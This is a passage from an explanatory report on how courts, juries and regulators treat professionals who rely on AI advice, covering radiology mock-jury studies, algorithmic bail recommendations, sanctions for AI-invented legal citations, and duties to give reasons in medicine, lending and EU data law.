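False alarms can mislead jurors in the other direction. If a program flags 20 of those 1,000 scans, including all 10 that show bleeding, half of its alarms are false. Yet a flag still raises the chance of bleeding from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2. That would be a strong reason to look again, especially before another physician gives the patient a drug that makes bleeding worse. Jurors can therefore accept a reason based on an error rate even when it is unsound, and they would need to know how common the condition is to tell.

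### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues tested one way for a radiologist to disagree with the AI without being penalized for it in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026). Their 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient then received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage.

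In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. 74.7% of participants (106 of 142) sided with the patient after the single reading, compared with 52.9% (74 of 140) after the double reading.

Participants evidently blamed the radiologist less in the second version, although the patient was no better off and one could argue that missing a bleed twice is harder to excuse. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the researchers did not study why. One possibility is that the first reading shows the radiologist had formed an opinion and didn't just dismiss the AI's warning. Another is that two readings sound more careful than one. The second version both added a reading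 and placed it before the AI's result, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Testing a version with two readings after the AI's result would help.

In the earlier experiment, 56.3% sided with the patient when the radiologist had no AI. The double reading brought the share close to that figure, so it seems to have removed roughly all of the penalty, although this compares two separate experiments. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that nobody yet knows whether a double reading helps when the AI also misses the abnormality.

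Reading twice takes longer, and Bernstein leaves it to each practice to weigh the time against the legal protection. Reading only once also has drawbacks. Grayson Baird, one of his co-authors, told Penn State that radiologists have good reason not to disagree with AI, since a mistaken disagreement will count against them in court. If they give in to a warning they think is false, the patient faces more tests and worry, and healthcare becomes more expensive for everyone.

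Double reading might also make radiologists more accurate. In the AJMC interview *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein said his team had found that mistaken AI results can lead radiologists into errors they did not make without AI. Forming an opinion before seeing the AI result could help prevent this, but the mock-jury experiment measured only blame.

### A judge gets no cover

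Judges face a similar problem. If a judge releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice and the defendant then hurts somebody, anyone who reads the file can see the algorithm's score. Several legal scholars have therefore predicted that judges will follow algorithms to protect themselves from blame.

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested whether the public reacts this way in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*. They told 2,765 Americans about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver later caused another drunk-driving accident and killed a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone. In others an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both advised the judge, who either agreed when they recommended probation or overrode them when they recommended prison. Participants then said how much they blamed the judge.

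People blamed a judge who followed the algorithm slightly more than a judge who decided alone, by about 9% of the length of the scale. Overriding the algorithm increased blame by about 6%. The difference between these two increases was not statistically significant, nor was the difference between advice from an algorithm and advice from a probation officer. Participants put some blame on the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result. In a later sample of 1,423 people, neither following nor overriding the algorithm made a significant difference to how much people blamed the judge.

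The later survey also suggested two explanations. People who trust experts blamed the judge more for overriding the algorithm, while people who distrust them blamed the judge less, so the two effects partly cancelled out. Some participants also seemed to think that a judge who followed the algorithm had failed in the job of using their own judgment. Ozer and colleagues are cautious about this second explanation because their method for tracing causes is vulnerable to confounding.

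These results conflict less with the radiology experiments than they appear to. In both settings, people who shared the AI's mistake were blamed about as much as people who had no AI. But overriding correct advice greatly increased blame for radiologists and barely increased it for the judge. One plausible reason is that the radiologist missed a bleed that was already on the scan, while the judge had to decide before the drunk driver's second accident, when even a good prediction that he would reoffend could have turned out wrong. People may also expect a judge, but not someone reading a scan, to weigh mercy and punishment.

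### What judges do when an algorithm backs them

Judges in Kentucky behaved as though a recommendation would protect them from blame. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 bail decisions there from March 2011 to June 2013. After an arrest, a court officer phoned a judge to describe the case, and could mention the defendant's risk level. The level came from a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions, a far simpler tool than modern AI. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail.

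In June 2011 a new law made release without money bail the recommendation for everyone at low or moderate risk. The checklist and the risk levels stayed the same. A judge who disagreed could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

If judges only wanted information, the recommendation should have changed nothing, because it told them nothing about the defendant that the risk level didn't. Albright's model explains why it might matter anyway. Let p be the chance that a released defendant misses court or gets arrested again, and B the public anger the judge would then face. Let q be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and J the cost the judge attaches to jailing someone. The judge demands money if

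q × J < p × B.

Suppose q = 0.5, J = 3, p = 0.2 and B = 10 (all invented). The judge's expected loss is qJ = 1.5 from demanding money and pB = 2 from releasing the defendant, so the judge demands money. Now suppose B falls to 6 because the judge can say that the law recommended release. The expected loss from release falls to 1.2, so the judge releases the defendant, even though the defendant is just as likely to reoffend as before.

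After the law took effect, release without money bail in low- and moderate-risk cases rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, while high-risk cases did not show a similar rise. Some of this increase may have come from judges who began using risk levels they had previously ignored, since the law also made officers report them. Albright estimated that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases, and adjusted for the rest. For defendants just below the high-risk cutoff, the recommendation alone raised release without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points from a base of 16%, or by 30–40%.

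Albright did not measure how the public reacted to these decisions. The claim that judges felt less exposed is inferred from their behavior, and other explanations are possible. The recommendation came from the state legislature, so judges may have felt they should respect it. Some may have found it easier to accept it than to give a reason for rejecting it.

So Kentucky's judges and the participants in the survey by Ozer and colleagues may both be reacting as they appear to. Judges could be wrong about how readily the public would excuse them. They may also be thinking of a different audience, such as a newspaper or an election opponent. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after someone released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics complained that the bail did not fit the risk assessment. Ordinary members of the public who read one paragraph about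 a judge, by contrast, aren't trying to remove anyone from office.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by released defendants hardly changed, so the extra compliance probably protected judges more than it protected the public.

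Judges also have a reason to err on the side of jailing defendants. People can see the mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody finds out if a jailed defendant would have behaved well. For the same reason, Ozer and colleagues couldn't test how the public reacts when a judge jails someone unnecessarily.

### From a written case to a real trial

Written cases are useful for isolating the effect of a single fact. The experiment randomly assigned participants to a case with one reading of the scan or a case with two, so the 22-point gap between the groups very likely comes from that detail. Real lawsuits can't provide such a clean comparison, because most end in private settlements and those that reach court take years.

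The percentages are poor forecasts of verdicts. Real jurors hear from expert witnesses, and in a case like the chemotherapy one, each side could hire one to explain why a careful physician would or would not have trusted the AI. Jurors also see far more detail and have to reach a decision together.

Group decisions could make a small difference much larger. If 12 people were drawn at random from a population in which 74.7% side with the patient, as after the single reading, a majority would start out on the patient's side about 94% of the time. At 52.9%, as after the double reading, this would happen about 47% of the time. Deliberation and expert testimony could then widen or close the gap, but none of these experiments tested either.

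Settlements depend on these guesses too. Both sides bargain based on what a jury would probably do, so a hospital's lawyers might offer less if the records show a separate first reading. Tobia and colleagues make this point about their own results. But a settlement depends on what the lawyers and insurers expect, and the researchers in these studies didn't ask them.

The medical experiments also leave out how often each choice leads to harm. Tobia and colleagues say that a large enough difference in harm should outweigh the legal incentive to follow the AI's advice. Their results don't show whether a hospital should buy an AI system, since every physician in their scenarios already had one.

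### Correctness, conformity or effort?

Every decision in the experiments ended in harm, so the experiments don't show that third parties reward correct decisions. Real malpractice juries rarely hear about good outcomes either. People do notice whether the AI was right. In medicine, they are harder on someone who refused correct advice, though the advice may have looked much less convincing beforehand.

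Conformity protects decision-makers less than the theory of the cautious physician predicts. American participants rated physicians 0.3 to 0.7 points higher out of seven for sticking to standard care, and 0.4 to 1.2 points higher for agreeing with the AI. The radiology results suggest that the second difference mostly reflects the penalty for refusing good advice. Following an algorithm did not protect judges from public blame.

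The most striking result supports visible effort, although it comes from one experiment with 282 people and one kind of scan. Reading the scan twice made the radiologist no less wrong, but it changed about a fifth of the participants' votes. A physician prescribing antibiotics could do the equivalent by writing down a dose and her reasons before the AI system shows its own. This might even improve her decisions if she really thinks about the patient first. But a tired physician could enter the guideline dose every time without thinking, and her record would look the same to a jury.

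## What must lawyers and judges be able to show when they have used AI?

A judge who doubts a lawyer's argument can look up the cases behind it, whereas a jury has to guess how careful a radiologist was. American and English courts decide disputes partly by precedent, meaning they follow what higher courts decided in similar cases. So when a lawyer writes that a city owes somebody money and cites a decision from 1971, that decision is the reason for the claim. If no court made that decision, or the court decided something else, the claim is only the lawyer's opinion.

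Checking is also easy, because judges, their clerks and opposing lawyers all use databases of published decisions, and opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to find mistakes. Few physicians face such inspection, so law is the clearest test of whether AI advice gives its users sound reasons.

### How an invented case gets into court

In November 2025 the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi, was fighting a lawsuit over legal fees. One of its briefs (written arguments to the judge) cited *Miller v. City of Greenville*, 243 So. 2d 81, 83 (Miss. 1971). The citation refers to page 83 of a decision that starts on page 81 of volume 243 of the Southern Reporter, second series. The case is invented, although Greenville is a real city in Mississippi.

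Language models do this easily because citations follow a strict pattern and the training text contains huge numbers of them. A model can fill in a likely town, volume and year without having any particular decision to go on. Some lawyers may hardly notice that they are using one. A British prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court in 2026, and it apparently came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted by guestposter (2026), in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*

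An invented case reaches the judge only if nobody looks it up before filing the brief. The lawyer copies the citation into the brief, and a colleague may sign it too. After it is filed, a clerk or an opponent searches a database for the citation and finds nothing, or finds a different case. The judge can then issue an order to show cause, which requires the lawyers to explain why they should not be punished, and can tell them to bring copies of the cases.

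*Mata v. Avianca* made the problem famous in 2023. Roberto Mata said that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. The airline replied that he had sued too late, and his lawyers answered with a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, the judge asked for copies, and Mata's lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" and sanctioned two lawyers with a $5,000 fine (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). He faulted them for their conduct afterwards as well as for the brief, writing that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the truth when the airline first questioned the decisions.

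### Both sides in Mississippi

The Aberdeen lawsuit was stranger because both sides had cited invented cases. In *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen*, a sanctions order of 8 June 2026, Judge Sharion Aycock's court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, found six of them in three filings. All four lawyers learned of the problem from the judge. Apparently neither side had tried to read the cases the other cited.

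Each side had a lead lawyer from another state. The court's rules require out-of-state lawyers to work with a local lawyer, who also signs the filings and shares responsibility for the case.

| Lawyer | What the judge faulted | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Withers's lead lawyer | She drafted with an AI program and verified nothing, in several filings. The judge did not believe that she had never heard of invented cases. | $2,500 fine, a two-year ban from the district's federal court, and a course on AI |
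| The city's lead lawyer | She used an AI research tool knowing that it was not built for Mississippi law, and ignored her own firm's rule to verify its output. | $3,500 fine and a two-year ban |
| Withers's local lawyer | She discussed the substance of the filings but did not check the citations. | $1,000 fine and removal from the case |
| The city's local lawyer | He had let the lead lawyer add his signature to filings he had not read. | $1,000 fine and removal from the case |

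The judge also sent the order to the lawyers' state bars. She found that the two lead lawyers had acted in bad faith and that the two local ones had merely been careless.

The main rule she applied, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, is a form of process accountability. Anyone who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the legal claims have support in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. Judges assess the inquiry as of the time of signing, and good intentions are no defence. A written policy does not protect a lawyer who ignores it. The city's lead lawyer was a partner in a firm that required staff to verify AI output, and the judge counted this against her because it showed that the lawyer knew the risk.

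The city's lead lawyer also argued that her statements of the law were correct even though the cases were fake. Aycock gave her no credit for this. She quoted an Alabama judge who had called such a coincidence "a stroke of pure luck" in 2025. The Alabama judge thought a lighter penalty would tempt lawyers who already felt sure of their conclusions to skip the checking. The deterrence argument seems right. If correct conclusions excused invented authorities, confident lawyers would have little reason to look up the cases, even though they are sometimes wrong about the law.

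Being right can still help the client. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who tracks these cases, says in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that some lawyers win despite invented citations "because they were right on the merits". In one case in the article, the judge fined the lawyer $1,000 but still granted part of what he asked for. The court decides the dispute on the actual law and judges the lawyer by whether they checked their work, a distinction that the idea of defensible advice can blur.

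But the separation often fails, and clients suffer for it. Aycock called off a trial set for March 2026 and gave Withers and the city 60 days to find new lawyers. A federal judge in New York went further and ended a case as a sanction, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The $39K was what the lawyer owed the opposing lawyers who had uncovered his AI use.

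### The colleague who signed and the lawyer who owned up

Judges disagree about how harshly to treat local lawyers. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two of them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, the local lawyer, had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway. In January 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found that two lawyers had failed in their duties, but fined only the one who had drafted the filing. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that the other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a Philadelphia lawyers' group as a lesson.

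The Mississippi local lawyers had also accepted responsibility and reported themselves to the state bar, yet they lost the case and had to pay $1,000 each. Aycock noted that the federal courts in her region had no uniform framework for choosing penalties. A lawyer can therefore know that a careless signature breaches a duty, but cannot predict the penalty.

Candour is a more reliable protection. Choe-Groves (2026), a federal judge hearing a case in Delaware, declined to punish a lawyer who explained how unreviewed AI text had got into his argument and understood how serious this was. She contrasted him with a lawyer in another case who knew that nobody could find a cited decision and kept quiet.

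Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026) describes a lawyer in an employment case who withdrew fake citations but told the judges only that the material "did not come from a verified review of the cited opinions." The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held him liable for some of the other side's legal fees and referred him for possible discipline. The judges suspected he had used AI, but said they expected accurate work whether a machine or the lawyer had made up the cases.

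In most of these disputes, courts want a justification, which means the lawyer must produce the cited decision and show that it supports the point. They have little interest in an explanation of why the model gave its answer, but they do want a truthful account of what the lawyer did, particularly once something has gone wrong.

### The duty to check

The American Bar Association set out lawyers' professional duty in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, but it interprets model rules that most states have adopted in some form. Under the opinion, lawyers may use generative AI if they check its output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require. For instance, a lawyer who has tested a program on a sample of contracts may not need to reread every contract it summarises. For court filings, lawyers must review the citations and correct any errors.

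Sampling makes sense for contracts but not for citations because each authority in a brief is another chance for error. Suppose a research tool invents or misdescribes one authority in 100, and its errors are independent. A brief with 30 authorities would have a 26% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99³⁰). A lawyer who spot-checked five of the 30 would usually miss the error.

England's High Court took a similar position in *Ayinde* in June 2025, when it heard two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five non-existent decisions in a homeless man's claim against a London council. In the other, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his own client's research. The judges said that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources such as official law reports, even when someone else did the research. They warned that guidance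 alone was not enough and that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers needed to take practical steps. An earlier judge in the council case had thought one of the barrister's legal points perfectly reasonable, although the case she cited for it was fake.

The warning did not stop it. By 28 October 2026, a tracker kept by a barrister had reached 100 confirmed or suspected British cases (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

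Courts are now adding a duty to verify citations to their procedures. Florida requires anyone who signs a filing to confirm that the authorities exist and that the citations are accurate. Other courts also ask about the AI tool. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks such orders, lists one that requires the parties to name the tool, identify the passages it drafted and certify that those passages are accurate. Identifying the passages helps the judge decide where to look first, but it could also discourage honest disclosure, since lawyers might expect the judge to read those passages more suspiciously. Florida's rule avoids this problem because it covers every authority, whether a person or an AI found it.

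### Counting the cases

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. It covers dozens of countries, and its coverage of the United States is especially good because court records are easier to get there. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that an entry normally requires a court or tribunal to have found, or implied, that a party relied on material invented by AI. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He leaves out mere accusations by an opponent, and many fake citations with no link to AI. Most entries involve people representing themselves, who may have no colleague to check their work and no legal database.

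The number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November and would reach about 200 at the same pace. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

That reading is plausible, but the database counts only the errors that somebody notices. If models now invent fewer cases and misdescribe more real ones, a quick search would expose fewer of their errors, and some would stay in briefs without being counted.

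### Real cases that do not support the point

Lawyers need to check several things about each authority, because one that passes one check can still fail the next. A case can be real, for example, and still give no support to the argument it is cited for.

| Check | How a lawyer does it | An error that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Look up the citation | A real case with an invented quotation |
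| Do the quoted words appear in it? | Search the text | A false paraphrase without quotation marks |
| Does the decision support the point? | Read the relevant part | A decision that a higher court later overturned |
| Is it still good law? | Look at later decisions that cite it | An accurate argument that hurts the client |

(Hicks gives the last kind of error as the far end of the range of AI's legal mistakes.)

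Software can do the first two checks almost instantly. The third takes reading and judgment, because lawyers can disagree in good faith about how far a decision extends. The court may have made a remark that did not affect the result, or the facts may differ in a way that matters. An AI's false description of a decision can therefore look like ordinary, slightly aggressive advocacy.

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, a lawyer corrected an error at the second check but not the one at the third. The plaintiffs filed their brief on 22 January 2026. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, the defendants' reply five days later pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had used AI to revise the brief without verifying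 the citations, and filed a corrected version. He had removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*).

This lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of the tool he used. He had asked a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations. The court fined him $2,500 for failing to verify the brief and did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*. His documented process failed because he signed the brief without making sure that anyone had compared its sentences with the decisions it cited, although the process would have looked respectable on paper.

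Specialised research tools were supposed to prevent such errors by retrieving real decisions before answering. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested leading products in 2024 with more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it, and found rates of 17% to 33%. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites these figures from the 2025 journal version of the study. Retrieval helps with the first row of the table above because the tool starts with decisions that exist, but it helps much less with the third row because the model still writes its own description of those decisions.

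AI models have improved a great deal since 2024, so those percentages are history. They also came from questions chosen partly to be difficult, and an ordinary week of legal research would probably have produced fewer errors. But specialised tools were still producing false citations recently enough to bring lawyers before judges in 2026. The eight fake citations in the Pennsylvania case came from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools", in words quoted by Mealey's' *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI’s Fake Cites* (2026). (Whether citations help readers outside law to catch wrong answers is a separate matter.)

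### When the judge's own reasons are invented

Judges also owe reasons, which losing parties rely on to appeal. In July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. His order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed to the law four phrases that were not in it, and cited statements from four people who do not appear in the record. The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order with a backdated version that still cited a non-existent case, took the original off the public docket and called the mistakes "clerical" (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*).

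When a senator asked whether AI was responsible, Wingate (2025) answered that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity and that someone had posted an early draft before the usual review. He explained that he had called the errors "clerical" because they lay in unconfirmed information and did not affect the core legal reasoning or the result. The lawyer in the Aberdeen case made a similar argument, saying that she had the law right even if the cases she cited were wrong.

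On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit appeals court cancelled the later, longer-lasting injunction and ordered a different judge to take over the case. The majority cited "extraordinarily grave errors", including what it saw as misreadings of Supreme Court decisions, and said it was lucky that the state had kept a copy of the withdrawn order. The court did not decide whether the law was constitutional, so Wingate's conclusion may still be correct. He had removed the order because he thought a flawed opinion would confuse people, but anyone who wanted to know how he had first reached his decision needed to see it.

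In July 2025, the month of Wingate's original order, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out false quotations and misreported outcomes. Neals later said that an intern had used ChatGPT against his chambers' policy. Wingate's new procedure is harder to ignore than a policy because a second clerk reviews each draft, and staff print every cited case and attach it to the final version. Printing the cases exposes any that don't exist, but a clerk could still attach a real one without reading it.

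### Scores and other machine evidence

Lawyers and judges cannot check a program's numerical output by looking up a citation. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The company treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis could check the answers about himself but not how the program had weighed them. He argued that this violated his right to due process.

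Wisconsin's supreme court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. A score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports must also include a warning to judges that the method is secret, that the program compares defendants with a national sample, and that some studies have raised concerns about how it classifies minority offenders.

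The court thus accepted the judge's reasons for the sentence in place of an explanation of how the program worked. This protects a defendant if the judge's other reasons are real. The trial judge in *Loomis* said that he would have given the same sentence without the score, but nobody can test that, and a judge who has already seen "high risk" can easily find supporting reasons in a criminal record. The warnings have a similar weakness, since judges learn from them to be cautious but not how much to discount the score.

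Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the standard for expert testimony to machine output that a party offers at trial without an expert witness, such as a program's estimate of a car's speed from a video. Like an expert's estimate under Rule 702, the program's estimate would have to rest on enough data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Output from simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The federal judiciary published the draft in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The rule is not in force. Even if it gets every approval it needs, including the Supreme Court's, and Congress does not object, it could not take effect before December 2027.

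Critics worry that the rule might encourage parties to do without an expert, who can answer questions under oath. Supporters can reply that parties already offer AI output as evidence and judges need some way to test it. Suppose the hospital in the antibiotic case wanted to use its system's "2 grams, confidence 94%" to prove that the dose was right. Under the draft rule, its lawyers would have to show what data the system had learned from, how often it was right, and whether it worked for young accident victims whose kidneys clear drugs unusually fast.

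## What reasons must doctors, lenders and public bodies be able to give?

A lawyer who cites a case has to be able to produce it. The duties of other people who act on AI advice vary more. A physician may have to convince a court that she was careful. An American lender has to tell rejected applicants what counted against them, even if the reasons sound silly. An Australian benefits office can demand repayment only from people who owe it money.

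| Rule | Who can invoke it | What it mainly requires |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence law in medicine | An injured patient | Sound reasons |
| US exemption for medical advice software | The regulator | A documented basis for each recommendation |
| US law on loan refusals | The rejected applicant | The actual reasons |
| EU data protection law | A person subject to an automated decision | The actual reasons, in a form the person can contest |
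| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The regulator | A process for human oversight |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by the decision | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Australian law on benefit debts | The person asked to repay | A correct result |

The "actual reasons" for a decision are the ones that produced it, whether or not they are good. A lender can comply with a law that requires them by reporting them faithfully, even if they don't justify the decision.

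### The careful physician

To win a malpractice case in the United States or Germany, a patient generally has to prove that the physician owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. A physician breaches the duty by failing to meet the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful physician would have done. According to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), American physicians have to meet this standard whether or not they used AI, and no federal statute makes the software's maker share responsibility in every case. Hospitals are sometimes liable too. The law professor Brian Sheppard told AJMC that software companies usually face little risk of liability, and he expects them to get better at protecting themselves.

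Courts have no separate test for AI advice. They treat it as one of the circumstances the physician faced, and its effect on her legal position depends on how they define careful practice. Courts used to judge this mainly by what physicians customarily do. According to Tacconelli and colleagues, both countries have moved towards the more flexible question of what a competent physician would have done with the knowledge and resources available.

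In the antibiotic case, custom favours the guideline dose of 1 gram. The flexible test could favour 2 grams if the system showed the physician a result indicating fast kidney clearance and the hospital policy that allows a higher dose. It might then be careless of her to ignore both. Showing her only "2 grams, confidence 94%" would probably not have that effect. So whether a recommendation changes what the law requires of her can depend on the evidence shown with it.

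Negligence law is designed to excuse some wrong decisions. If a doctor gives 1 gram of a drug and nothing in the patient's chart suggests unusual kidneys, she has probably met the standard of care, even though the patient needed twice as much. Doctors are also not liable for careless decisions that do no harm, because a patient without an injury has no case. A well-argued wrong decision would fail the standard only if an expert could show that a careful physician would have seen the flaw in the argument.

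### Software that shows its sources

American law rewards developers who make medical advice easy to review. Software that helps to diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device, so its developer may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. A law of December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is non-binding guidance on how the agency reads the exemption. Software has to meet four conditions:

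1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as test results, guidelines and published studies.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

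The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The consultancy Hardian Health notes in *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* that the agency has relaxed its reading of the third condition since 2022. The FDA used to expect a list of options, but now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

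The fourth condition comes closest to requiring that advice be defensible. The FDA recommends that developers identify the information the software uses, describe in plain language how they built and tested it, and flag anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review.

Two of the FDA's examples are nearly identical programs. One ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient, and the other ranks authorised treatments for depression. Both search a database of clinical studies using the patient's diagnosis and demographics, and neither is for urgent use.

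| What the physician gets | Chemotherapy program | Depression program |
|---|---|---|
| Full reports of the studies | Yes, with a summary of each study's strength | No |
| The studies that best match this patient | Yes | No |
| Warnings from the drug's label | Yes | No |
| Legal status | Exempt, if it meets the other three conditions | Medical device |

The only difference is in what the programs show. Suppose the chemotherapy program ranks an inferior drug first because its database lacks a large recent trial. The studies it displays are real and do favour that drug. The program must also show how its developers selected the studies, so an oncologist might notice the gap, but she could easily read everything and agree with the ranking. The program would still be exempt, and the FDA might never examine it. The depression program would still count as a device even if it ranked treatments perfectly.

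This makes sense only if professionals catch most of the errors that reach them. The exemption depends on whether they could review the advice, and a developer doesn't have to show that they will. (Whether human review works in practice is a separate matter.)

The hospital's antibiotic system probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption, because a patient in intensive care with a serious infection needs treatment quickly. Even if there were plenty of time, a bare "2 grams, confidence 94%" would fail the fourth condition. The exemption also doesn't cover software that advises patients directly, presumably because most patients could not judge a clinical study.

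### What a rejected borrower hears

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require American lenders who refuse an application to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) explains how this applies to complex models. The reasons must be the main factors the lender actually used, so it can't just write that the applicant's score was too low or tick the closest reason on a standard form.

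A lender using a simple points system can easily identify the main reasons for refusing a loan. Suppose an applicant needs 600 points and gets 560. Compared with a typical successful applicant, she lost 45 points for a new job and 20 for an old car, so the lender reports the job and the car. A complex model might instead refuse only applicants who have both a new job and a high rent. Changing either one would lead to approval, so the lender has no obvious way to say which was the main reason.

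Lenders can use a second program that approximates their model and picks out the factors that seem to matter most. The CFPB warned that lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may not be possible for the most opaque models. A lender that cannot give accurate reasons is not allowed to use the model.

The CFPB withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, on which the circular had relied, so lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, however complicated their models are. But the bureau's published warning that complexity is no defence has been withdrawn, and some lenders may therefore expect the bureau to enforce the duty less eagerly.

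A lender must disclose its actual reasons for refusing a loan but need not show that they were good ones, which is almost the reverse of a lawyer's duty. In the circular's example, if the age of an applicant's car counted against her, the lender must say so, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why the car's age mattered.

Even so, the duty to give reasons exposes inaccurate records and illegal reasons. An applicant who is told that she missed payments, and knows she didn't, can get the record corrected. A lender whose real reason is illegal, such as marital status, has to admit it, lie or stop using it. The duty doesn't expose poor decisions based on accurate data and lawful factors. It also doesn't expose loans that borrowers can't afford, because lenders owe reasons only when they refuse credit or take some other unfavourable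 action.

### Ten euros a month

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the company had scored her, it said it had given equal weight to certain data about her. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The company gave no further explanation, so CK went back to court to enforce the ruling. That court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), what people in her position must be told.

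The answer, in CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), is an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. It has to be short and clear enough for the person to understand which data the company used and to contest the result. A mathematical formula isn't enough, and neither is a description of every step. But it could be enough to say how far different data would have changed the outcome, for instance that CK would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. (The address is an invented example.)

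Companies can't avoid the duty by saying their systems are complex. If the method is a trade secret, they have to show the protected information to a regulator or court, which decides how much of it the person may see. They can't simply refuse, as the maker of the sentencing program in *Loomis* did.

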